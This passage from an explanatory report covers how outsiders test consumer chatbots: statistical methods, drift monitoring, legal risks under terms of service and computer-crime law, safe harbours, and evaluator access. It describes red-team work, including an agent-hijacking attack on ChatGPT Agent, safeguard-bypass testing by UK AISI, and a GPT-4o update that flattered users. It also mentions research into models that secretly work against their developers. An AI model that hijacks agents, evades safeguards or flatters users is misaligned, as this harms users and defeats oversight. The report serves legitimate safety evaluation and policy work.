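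The remedy is to *cluster* the results, treating all the answers to one prompt as a group when calculating the uncertainty, as Klem and Peters did. In their study, GPT-4o gave the same grade to all three chat-window answers in 75.8% of cases. The share was 87.5% for validation and 66.5% for indirectness, so they learned more from repeating a prompt for some behaviours than for others.

Each reply in a long conversation depends on the earlier ones, so Kirgis and colleagues based their intervals on the differences between the 14 conversations for each model and route, instead of treating 280 replies as independent. They multiplied the standard error by 1.96, which suits large samples. The usual multiplier for 14 conversations is 2.16, which would make the intervals about 10% wider.

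A *paired design* makes a comparison of two systems more precise. The tester sends the same prompts to both systems and compares the results prompt by prompt. Some prompts are harder than others, but a hard prompt is hard for both systems, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. If the tester gave each system different prompts, one might do better just because it got easier ones.

The uncertainty also depends on how far the tester wants to generalise. Wang and colleagues estimated the average gap between API and chat window at 3.4 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.6, allowing for the gap to differ between benchmarks. When they kept the same nine benchmarks and redrew the questions at random 10,000 times, they got 3.2 points, with a much narrower interval from 2.8 to 3.6. The narrow interval suits a claim about these nine benchmarks. A claim about benchmarks in general needs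 the wide one, and neither covers ordinary conversations.

Testers who make many comparisons will find some differences by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, 63 comparisons between identical systems would produce about three false alarms on average. Wang and colleagues corrected for this in their 63 comparisons, as did Klem and Peters in their 16. A tester who tries 63 subjects and publishes only the three worst hides the problem from readers.

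### Products that change

Even a careful measurement can go out of date without notice. As *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts, an early and much-cited study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. The study also put the same questions to the same version again and reported disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. So if two rounds of a test differ on 5% of the answers, the model may not have changed.

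Repeated monitoring can reveal changes that companies don't announce. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AI Watchman. Every two weeks, it asks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and records when they refuse. It uses a fixed version of each page, so an edit on Wikipedia can't be mistaken for a change in a model.

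In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more pages about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 started refusing material about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues point to political events at the time, including a Texas bill on abortion pills, but the timing alone can't show why the refusals changed.

A change in the tester's method can look like a change in the model. From 15 August, the researchers shortened pages that a GPT model had refused as too long and asked again. In GPT-4.1's first round, 103 of 166 refusals had cited length, so this step alone could lower the refusal rate, but it can't easily explain the rise for Israel. The software also recognises most refusals by phrases that the researchers collected in the first round. If a model later refused in new words, it would seem to have become more permissive.

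AI Watchman also tests APIs. It approximates ChatGPT by counting a page as refused if either the GPT model or OpenAI's separate moderation tool rejects it. AI Watchman switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in August 2025, so a jump in refusals at that point may come from the switch.

A more recent study, *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), separates several causes of change by having chatbots score political actions repeatedly, both within a day and across days, in the weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections. For every model, scores differed more between consecutive days than within the same day. One more day of news could hardly change a judgment of something done months earlier, so the researchers attribute the difference mostly to the order of the questions, which stayed the same within a day but changed between days. Over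 25 days, the scores for a quarter of the actions moved by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points for most of the chatbots, and by more than 1.15 for Mistral, whose system changed during the test. Without the same-day comparison, some of the randomness would have looked like drift.

A tester with only a few accounts is unlikely to detect an A/B test, in which a company gives some users an experimental version. If 5% of users get that version, there is an 86% chance that none of three accounts will get it, and a tester would need 59 accounts for a 95% chance that at least one does. When Wang and colleagues compared three ChatGPT accounts on the stereotype benchmark, the scores were 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points.

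In the same check, three accounts using Claude Sonnet scored about 84%, although Sonnet had scored 93.1% on the same questions in the main study. The researchers don't explain the difference in their description of the check. The software may have selected the wrong model, since the lower scores nearly match Claude Haiku's, or Anthropic may have changed Sonnet between the two rounds. The researchers' saved pages might settle the question if they show the model's name.

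Old versions often disappear before anyone can repeat a test. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, and the company withdrew it after about a week. A tester who sent the same prompts a week later could have found nothing wrong. In such cases the original transcripts are the only evidence left, and a failed replication doesn't show that the first tester was mistaken.

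A tester may not be able to learn from a company's announcements which model is in use. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about changes after release, warns that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one people are using. A tester can at least watch for changes during a study by sending the same few dozen prompts at the beginning, middle and end. If the answers differ more between these rounds than they do when the prompts are repeated on a single day, the tester should analyse the periods separately.

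### What a report needs to record

Other people can check a result only if the tester kept the right information. The most useful items are these:

- **Dates:** the date and time of every answer, with the time zone. For features that take time to start working, the record should also show when the tester switched them on or linked the accounts.
- **Account type:** the subscription plan, stated age, country and age of the account, and whether it had any history.
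- **Settings:** memory, web search, reasoning mode, standing instructions and parental controls, including those left at their defaults.
- **Displayed model name:** the name on the screen for each answer, or a note that the product displays none.
- **Full transcripts:** every message in the conversation, including those before the failure, with a screenshot or saved page.
- **Prompts:** all of them, in the order the tester sent them, including those that caused no failure, and an explanation of how the tester chose them.
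- **Grading:** the rubric, who or what applied it, what the graders knew about the source of each answer, and how often they agreed.
- **Exclusions:** how many answers the tester left out or requested again, and why.

Excluding answers can change a score considerably. Wang and colleagues left out expert-level factual questions that the chatbot did not attempt to answer. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 of 200 questions right and 60 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its accuracy is 62.5% without the declined questions and 50% with them. Either figure can be useful, but to compare it with another study, readers need to know how many questions the chatbot got right, got wrong and declined.

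The report should also distinguish planned analyses from those the testers thought of after seeing the data. Klem and Peters registered their main analyses publicly and labelled a later check on the emotional tone of the prompts as an addition. This makes it harder for testers to try several methods and report only the most striking result.

Some transcripts contain private details or instructions that could help somebody cause harm. The tester can remove those passages from the public version, mark where they were, and let other researchers who agree to keep the originals confidential inspect them.

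## May outsiders test a product without its owner's consent?

Many of the methods described so far violate chatbots' terms of use. A company may forbid automating a browser, creating an account for an invented teenager, or writing a prompt to get past a filter. Breaking these rules is usually a breach of contract rather than a crime, and the most likely consequence is a closed account. But companies have sued people who collected data from their sites, and a few kinds of testing can be crimes.

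### What do the terms forbid?

The table quotes the consumer terms of three large providers: OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and the US version of Google's *Terms of Service* (2026). Anthropic's terms were still dated 2025 in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
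| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 8 October 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
| Software that collects answers | Users may not "automatically or programmatically" extract output | No "automated or non-human means" without an API key or explicit permission | Not where it violates a page's "machine-readable instructions" |
| Account details | "Accurate and complete" | "Correct, current, and complete" | No "fake accounts" |
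| Getting past safeguards | No bypassing of "protective measures or safety mitigations" | No bypassing of "protective measures" | No "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" outside Google's own testing programmes |

Jailbreaking means using prompts to get around a model's rules. Google's rule on automation is the narrowest of the three because it depends on instructions such as a robots.txt file, which lists the pages on a website that automated software should not access.

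Persona accounts can conflict with the rules on account details, because an adult who registers as a 13-year-old gives false information, even if the reason is good. OpenAI also forbids users to share their accounts, so people who help a tester should enter the questions themselves, as the participants recruited by Wang, Ho and Koyejo did, rather than hand over a password.

OpenAI's separate terms for business customers forbid them to extract data by any method "other than as permitted through the APIs". Those terms govern ChatGPT Enterprise, which Wang and colleagues used for their browser collection, so on a plain reading the study needed OpenAI's permission. The researchers acknowledge that platforms' terms may restrict browser automation even for research. They advise users of their software to comply with applicable terms, but this is hard to do where those terms forbid what the software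 does.

Anthropic also prohibits conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to harm, "including reputational harms". Read literally, the rule could prohibit an accurate study that embarrasses the company.

Google is more open to research. Its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars users from manipulating a model into breaking Google's policies, but Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit is large enough. When it announced the change, Google also mentioned journalistic and academic uses. However, Google decides whether to grant an exception, and the policy describes no way to get a decision in advance.

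### Losing an account

All three companies can suspend a user who breaks the terms, and all have an appeals process. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning or explanation, an artist who was investigating whether it reproduced copyrighted images. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again.

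The evidence doesn't show how common such suspensions are. Longpre et al. withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers, and drew on informal discussions with colleagues who had chosen to do this work. Those discussions also suggested that researchers may pick safer subjects to avoid trouble, which is less visible than a suspension. For example, someone who needs a ChatGPT account for other projects has a good reason not to risk it by testing whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

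### Breach of contract or crime?

If a tester breaches a contract with the company, the company can close the account or sue, and a court may order the tester to stop or to pay for losses. The state prosecutes crimes, and the penalties can include prison. The distinction is less clear in the United States, where the main computer-crime statute also lets companies sue.

Collecting data from a website can breach a contract even if it doesn't violate computer-crime law. LinkedIn had a dispute with hiQ Labs, a firm that collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. In April 2022 a federal appeals court found serious reasons to doubt that this violated the computer-crime statute, but later that year a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

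Companies don't always win on contract either. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group behind the *Fake Friend* test of ChatGPT, partly for collecting posts in breach of X's terms. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its criticism. X appealed. A small research team might not be able to afford to defend such a lawsuit, even if it would win.

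### The law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. The Supreme Court narrowed the second offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the offence covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits to the user, such as particular files or databases, but not using permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

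A tester who logs in normally and asks improper questions seems to be in a similar position to Van Buren. But the Court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can.

In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington had already considered a practice similar to using persona accounts. A group of researchers, originally including Christian Sandvig (whose five audit designs appear earlier), wanted to test job websites for discrimination by using invented people. The court concluded that breaking the sites' terms in this way would not be a crime under the Act.

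Since 2022 the Department of Justice has also told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Under the same policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites isn't enough by itself to justify charges. But the policy doesn't bind courts or prevent companies from suing, and its definition of research covers only security flaws, which excludes testing a chatbot for bad tax advice.

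The risk rises when a tester gets around a block. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. That case predates *Van Buren*, but a tester who opens new accounts after a ban is still in a much weaker position than one who stops and appeals the ban.

| What the tester does | Contract with the provider | US computer-crime law |
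|---|---|---|
| Types ordinary questions from an honest account | Usually no breach | No apparent offence |
| Runs browser software on that account | Breach at OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly at Google | Unlikely to be a crime by itself |
| Registers an invented teenager | Breach at all three | Unlikely to be a crime by itself |
| Continues through new accounts after a ban | Probably a breach | Real risk, for civil claims too |
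| Deliberately opens another customer's records | Breach | Probably a crime without permission |

State laws and the facts of a case can change these answers. Other criminal laws may also apply, since some content is illegal to create for any purpose. Longpre and colleagues warn that this puts people who test image and video generators at particular risk.

Copyright law adds another uncertainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company might argue that its login system or filters are such measures. Every three years the US Copyright Office recommends temporary exemptions, one of which protects good-faith security research. A 2023 petition requested another for research into bias in generative AI.

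The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed that advice, so researchers got no new protection. The Office accepted that the research mattered, but concluded that an exemption would not help because the researchers' difficulties came from the platforms' control over access, not from section 1201. This reasoning suggests that copyright law is a smaller obstacle to researchers than the companies' power to close accounts.

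### The law in the EU and the UK

A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentionally entering a computer system without right by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. According to its preamble, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that is the only reason the access was unauthorised. This favours a tester who logs in normally but runs scripts despite a ban on them.

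Each EU member state writes its own criminal law, so testers have to check national rules. Since 2023, Belgium has protected people who look for security flaws without the owner's permission if they meet conditions such as prompt reporting. Portugal introduced a similar protection in December 2025. Neither law was designed for testing chatbots for bias or bad advice.

*FLARE-AI* (2026) cites initiatives by the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that promote immunity for researchers who act within authorised disclosure frameworks. Such immunity offers little protection to a tester whose target has no such framework.

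The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is less reassuring than the EU directive. A person commits its basic offence by using a computer to gain access to a program or data while knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if they defeat no security measure. Whether access is authorised depends on the consent of whoever controls it, so a company could argue that it consents to people typing questions but not to scripts or false accounts. A prosecution over a harmless audit seems unlikely. However, the Act contained no defence for security researchers in December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at one. Testers should check whether Parliament has since added it.

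The EU and the UK also restrict the bypassing of technical protection for copyrighted works, and neither has a general exemption for AI research.

Contract terms are slightly more favorable to European users. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same bans on automation and false details, but OpenAI must be "acting reasonably and objectively" when it suspends an account. The law of the user's country applies, and consumers can go to their local courts. In the United States, OpenAI sends most disputes to private arbitration unless the user opts out in time.

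### A promise not to punish research

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies remove much of this uncertainty themselves by offering a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. It has two parts:

- **Legal safe harbour:** The company promises not to sue over good-faith research. It treats the research as authorised under computer-crime law, makes no claim under section 1201, and waives the terms that would forbid the work.
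- **Technical safe harbour:** The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers a transparent appeal, and reinstates accounts that it suspended wrongly.

In return, researchers stay within the agreed scope, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they come across someone else's data, they stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

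The company should not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta's and Anthropic's safe harbours, which covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised account access, left that decision to the company. A researcher could follow every rule and still lose protection if the company decided otherwise.

No company can promise immunity from prosecution, so Longpre and colleagues also asked governments for clear guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for responsible testing that might produce illegal content.

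Under the technical safe harbour, universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, and the company could trace their use through API keys. This suits tests of models better than tests of products. A chat window has no API key, and the product may treat an account differently if the company has marked it as a researcher's. The proposal's alternative, a fair appeal after a suspension, seems more useful for product tests because the tester can look like any other customer until the account is suspended.

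### Who has made such promises?

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found its scope somewhat unclear. None of the seven developers they examined offered comprehensive protection, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

A year later, Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, presented a follow-up paper with 34 authors, *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They repeated the call for legal protection and added proposals for reporting flaws. They observed that companies' *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders to report flaws, often cover only security, and argued that bounties should also cover safety and trustworthiness.

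On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard promise that companies can adopt to protect good-faith AI researchers (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. They also grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms and support researchers who face third-party claims. CyberScoop reports that adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profile.

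The promise binds only the companies that adopt it, so a tester has to check whether the company in question displays the banner. If a shop adopts it, the supplier of the shop's model is not bound. The shop's support would help if the supplier complained, but the supplier could still close the tester's account.

Most of these schemes don't clearly cover ordinary failures. OpenAI's disclosure page invites reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws". Google launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025, but it excluded jailbreaks and harmful content and asked people to report them through the product's feedback button. A tester who finds that a shopping assistant serves speakers of Singaporean English worse, or that a city's chatbot misstates the law on tips, has not found a security flaw. HackerOne's promise applies to AI research as well as security research, so it may cover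 such work, but a careful tester would ask the company to confirm this in writing.

### The companies' reasons

Companies have good reasons not to allow every kind of testing. Someone looking for instructions to make a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and their prompts may look the same as a real researcher's. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbour would protect only those who could later show they had followed the rules, so malicious users would remain liable. This addresses the worry about lawsuits well, but it works less well for account suspensions, because an attacker may already have got what they wanted by the time anyone reviews their conduct. A company can reasonably suspend an account first and review it quickly afterwards, provided it reinstates real researchers.

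The objection that testing burdens a service is stronger when the service is small. Wang and colleagues planned to send ChatGPT about 14,600 prompts through its chat window over several weeks, and they cite a report that its users send billions every day. That many prompts would not burden OpenAI, but they could exhaust a small shop's budget.

Privacy is a stronger reason for limits. A tester who tries to make a chatbot reveal its memory or documents may obtain information about people who never agreed to take part, which breaches their privacy even if the tester means well.

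Companies also worry about misleading findings, sometimes with good reason. For example, news reports attributed the *Fake Friend* API results to ChatGPT. But keeping better records is a more suitable remedy than preventing the tests. If companies could forbid research because it might mislead, they could also forbid accurate research they didn't like.

### Keeping the harm small

Researchers can address some of these concerns without the owner's permission. Wang and colleagues capped their queries and collected no sensitive data. Harvey and colleagues needed only ordinary shopping questions for their dialect audit of Rufus. Most rules on harmful prompts don't apply to such an audit, and its results are closer to what customers experience.

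Testers can't answer every question with mild prompts. To learn how a product handles a suicidal teenager, a tester has to send it messages about suicide. The tester can still avoid asking for more dangerous detail than the test requires, and can stop once a failure is clear. A study that needs thousands of such messages is better done with the company's agreement, if the company will give it.

### How should a tester disclose a finding?

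Longpre and Appel designed a standard report for flaws in AI systems. It identifies the system, gives the dates and times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names any policy that the flaw violates. If the flaw is a bad answer, the report should also include how often relevant prompts produce such answers, so that the company can tell a rare mistake from a frequent one.

The tester may have to report a flaw to several companies, because its source may be unclear and another company's product may have the same flaw. Without a coordination centre, the tester has to find and contact each company separately. Longpre and Appel proposed a centre that would pass each report to everyone affected and set a suitable delay before publication. They also want companies to let people report anonymously and track the repair, which a plain email address doesn't allow.

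How long a tester should wait before publishing depends on who would gain from early publication. If a flaw lets strangers read customers' documents, publishing the method before the repair would help attackers, so the usual 90-day delay makes sense. If a chatbot tells employers that they may take workers' tips, secrecy protects nobody, and more people may act on the advice each day. The tester can then publish after giving the owner a few days to check the facts and respond. For some findings, the tester can warn the public about the failure immediately but withhold the exact prompts until the company has fixed it.

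## What access do companies give outside testers, and what can the law require?

A tester with an ordinary account sees little more than the public does. Companies can offer more access, from accounts they promise not to suspend to a desk in their offices, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as any user.

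The table lists the main forms of access, roughly from least to most. Some of them are proposals that companies could adopt.

| Form of access | Questions it newly answers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Can the product fail, and how often on the test prompts? | No independence, but the inner layers stay hidden |
| Approved research account | What happens in long tests of dangerous subjects that might get an ordinary account suspended? | The company knows who is testing |
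| Test account with a settable age, history and clock | Does a safeguard depend on age, past conversations or waiting time? | The company builds the invented past |
| Research API that reproduces the product | How common are rare failures, and do they change from week to week? | The company decides what the API leaves out |
| Logs | How often do real users meet the failure, and what did filters and staff do? | Users' privacy, and usually a secrecy agreement |
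| Control over single layers | Which layer caused the failure? | Secrecy about safeguards, and the altered system is no longer the product |
| A place inside the company | What did the company know, and does it follow its own rules? | The company chooses the evaluators and may redact their reports |

### Accounts made for testing

The simplest thing a company can do for testers is not ban their accounts. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company turned off account bans for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, which let the institute's testers keep attacking the safeguards. This makes testing faster, but the results may overstate how easily an ordinary attacker could succeed, because someone who sent the same messages might have been banned before getting past the safeguards.

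Test accounts that let testers set the history, clock and linking time could have resolved most of the dispute over parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens. Testers would not have had to spend weeks preparing the accounts.

But the company would have to write the software that creates the invented past, and a bug in that software could look like a failed safeguard. Memories loaded from a file may also affect the chatbot differently from memories it formed during real conversations. The tester should therefore build a few of the accounts through the ordinary app, which is slower, and check that they behave like the others.

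### Testing by invitation

OpenAI has invited outside experts to attack its systems since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), written by company staff, describes the choices involved in running these tests. The earliest testers may get a model with no safety measures. Later testers get a model with some of the measures, then a nearly complete system, and finally the released product.

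Early access lets the company fix faults before release. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode, for example, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Only the released product has all the protections for users, such as monitoring and account bans, but testing after release is too late to prevent the first harm.

OpenAI has also given testers access through an API, which suits scripted tests; the consumer product, which best imitates ordinary use; and a special grading platform, which can display several answers side by side. A report that experts "tested the chatbot" therefore means little unless it names the version and the type of access. OpenAI's staff generally choose the first topics to test, although the experts can add others.

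Two more recent OpenAI documents, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), define outside assessments mainly as tests of "frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. The two government tests of ChatGPT Agent in 2025 are more useful here because they examined a product.

ChatGPT Agent could operate a computer and visit websites for a user. Early access helped a team at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) understand how the system was built, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with an *agent hijacking* attack, in which hostile text makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions.

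The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack because it depended on ordinary software faults as well as the model's behaviour.

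UK AISI had deeper access. From May 2025, its testers looked for ways around the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also disabled individual protections on request so the testers could attack one part at a time.

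The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Tests of the complete product were especially useful because they revealed settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. A broadly effective attack now required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during its development, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned.

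Almost all of this detail comes from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic gave it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards, but gives little detail about the findings. The public can't tell from these accounts which faults remained.

### How much assurance does deeper access give?

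Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit. At the lowest level, an auditor spends weeks or a few months testing a system through an API, can turn safety classifiers on and off, and sees some internal documents. The second level adds months of work, interviews across the company and the ability to remove every safeguard. Brundage and colleagues say audits at both levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The top two levels are meant to catch such deception, but they were not yet feasible when the paper appeared.

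Advocates of company-wide audits want auditors to look beyond the public product, because its good behavior doesn't show whether an internal system is riskier or whether thieves could steal the company's models. That is a sensible aim for a company audit, but it can draw attention away from the product, where a teenager or a bank customer would encounter a failure. Someone still has to check what the finished chatbot says to them.

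### Records of real conversations

Logs could show the share of ordinary conversations in which a failure occurs, which is the main thing missing from outside tests. They could also show whether a filter changed an answer or an employee dismissed an alert. Journalists and academics usually can't demand records, but New York City's Comptroller could demand them from the office that ran the business chatbot, and so could challenge its accuracy figure.

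The privacy risk is high, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. One solution is to let researchers run their analysis on the company's computers and take away only totals, but this lets the company see the research. TikTok offers non-academic researchers this kind of environment. According to *TikTok's Research API* (2025), the company can monitor all work done there, and its employees check larger queries by hand before researchers receive any results. Under the same terms, a chatbot company would see the questions of researchers investigating it in advance.

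### Have the promises of September 2026 been kept?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying this out. By 15 October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had offices, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public as long as it does not reveal the hidden text.

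METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Testers had to negotiate for the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported editorial freedom in September, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

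Money can also compromise independence. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic itself requires independence, including no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it. METR seems to fit that standard better than Accenture does.

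OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a type of training that rewards a model for successful results.
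- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as intended.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

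Thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, can speak only to certain people, and are not assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same criticism. They were in conflict with the company, but the published terms support the complaint about limited access.

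These arrangements barely cover consumer products. OpenAI says its first assessments concern models "during training and internal use", so none of the four begins with what a ChatGPT user sees. METR has broader access at Anthropic, but not to customer data. If that includes users' conversations, as seems likely, even evaluators working inside the company can't count how often Claude gives users bad advice.

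### Does the law open the product?

The companies agreed to have the embedded evaluators, and the White House accord they signed in September is also voluntary. A law could require companies to continue providing access after a critical report, but existing laws differ in whether they provide access to the product, the model or only the paperwork.

The EU's AI Act provides the most access, though mainly to regulators. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents don't settle whether it complies, or when the Commission is investigating serious risks across the EU. The Commission can request access through an API or other means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. It has been able to enforce the rules for these models since August 2026. This power applies to the model, so an evaluation might not cover faults in the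 chatbot's memory or parental alerts.

Under Article 75, the Commission's AI Office can also supervise a system built on a model if the same company makes both, as with ChatGPT. But it supervises compliance with the Act, which places fairly few duties on an everyday chatbot. The company must tell people they are dealing with an AI and must not, for instance, exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways that cause significant harm. Other laws would normally cover a wrong answer about a refund. Neither article gives a university or newspaper its own right of access.

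Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, another EU law, does require very large online platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data for studying risks to society. This duty covers a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as one of these services, for example as a search engine. A service must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to be designated.

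Designation would be of limited help, because the term "publicly accessible data" fits social media posts, which others can retrieve, better than answers a chatbot writes for one person in a private conversation. Another part of Article 40 lets vetted researchers request internal data, which could in principle include records of how a chatbot's safeguards worked. Neither part clearly obliges a company to let researchers send new prompts.

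*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) notes that the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act for failing to give researchers sufficient access. In preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, the Commission also considered their procedures burdensome and their data incomplete or unreliable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly provides access to documents. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues compared the law with New York's RAISE Act and found that neither covered the harms they group as "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. These are among the harms that testers of consumer chatbots most want to measure.

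California's newer Adam's Law does address the product. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The Los Angeles Times reports that its requirements include crisis referrals, parental alerts and age assurance, and that OpenAI endorsed the bill.

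These requirements would help even outside testers who have no special access, because they give testers a stated standard to test against. Anyone can use a test account to check whether a chatbot refers a suicidal teenager to help. Parental alerts are harder to check from outside, so a regulator would need the company's logs.

### An API for the consumer route

Pu and colleagues propose that regulators legally require makers of consumer health chatbots to provide APIs that let researchers test the product as consumers use it, repeatedly and at scale. Unlike an ordinary model API, these would send each question through the product's deployment layers.

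They warn that memory and connected medical records, which their comparison left out, could widen the gap further. They cite a recent lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lung. An outsider can't recreate that user's settings through a standard API, let alone test a thousand variations of them.

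Wang and colleagues argue that testers must be able to control individual layers of the system to trace a change in behaviour to its cause. A research API would therefore be more useful if it also let testers hold the model version fixed or switch off retrieval.

Giving outside testers access seems technically feasible, since the chatbot's own web page already sends users' messages to a server. The company would have to document that route, keep it stable and control who uses it. It could reasonably worry about rivals copying its model and attackers posing as researchers. Vetting and usage limits would reduce both risks, but they would also let the company slow down or exclude its critics. A regulator or an independent body should therefore approve the researchers.

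Even an API that faithfully reproduced the chatbot's answers would not show testers everything that happens on the screen. For example, a request to compare two answers interrupted a test conversation about psychosis.

### When the official route shows less

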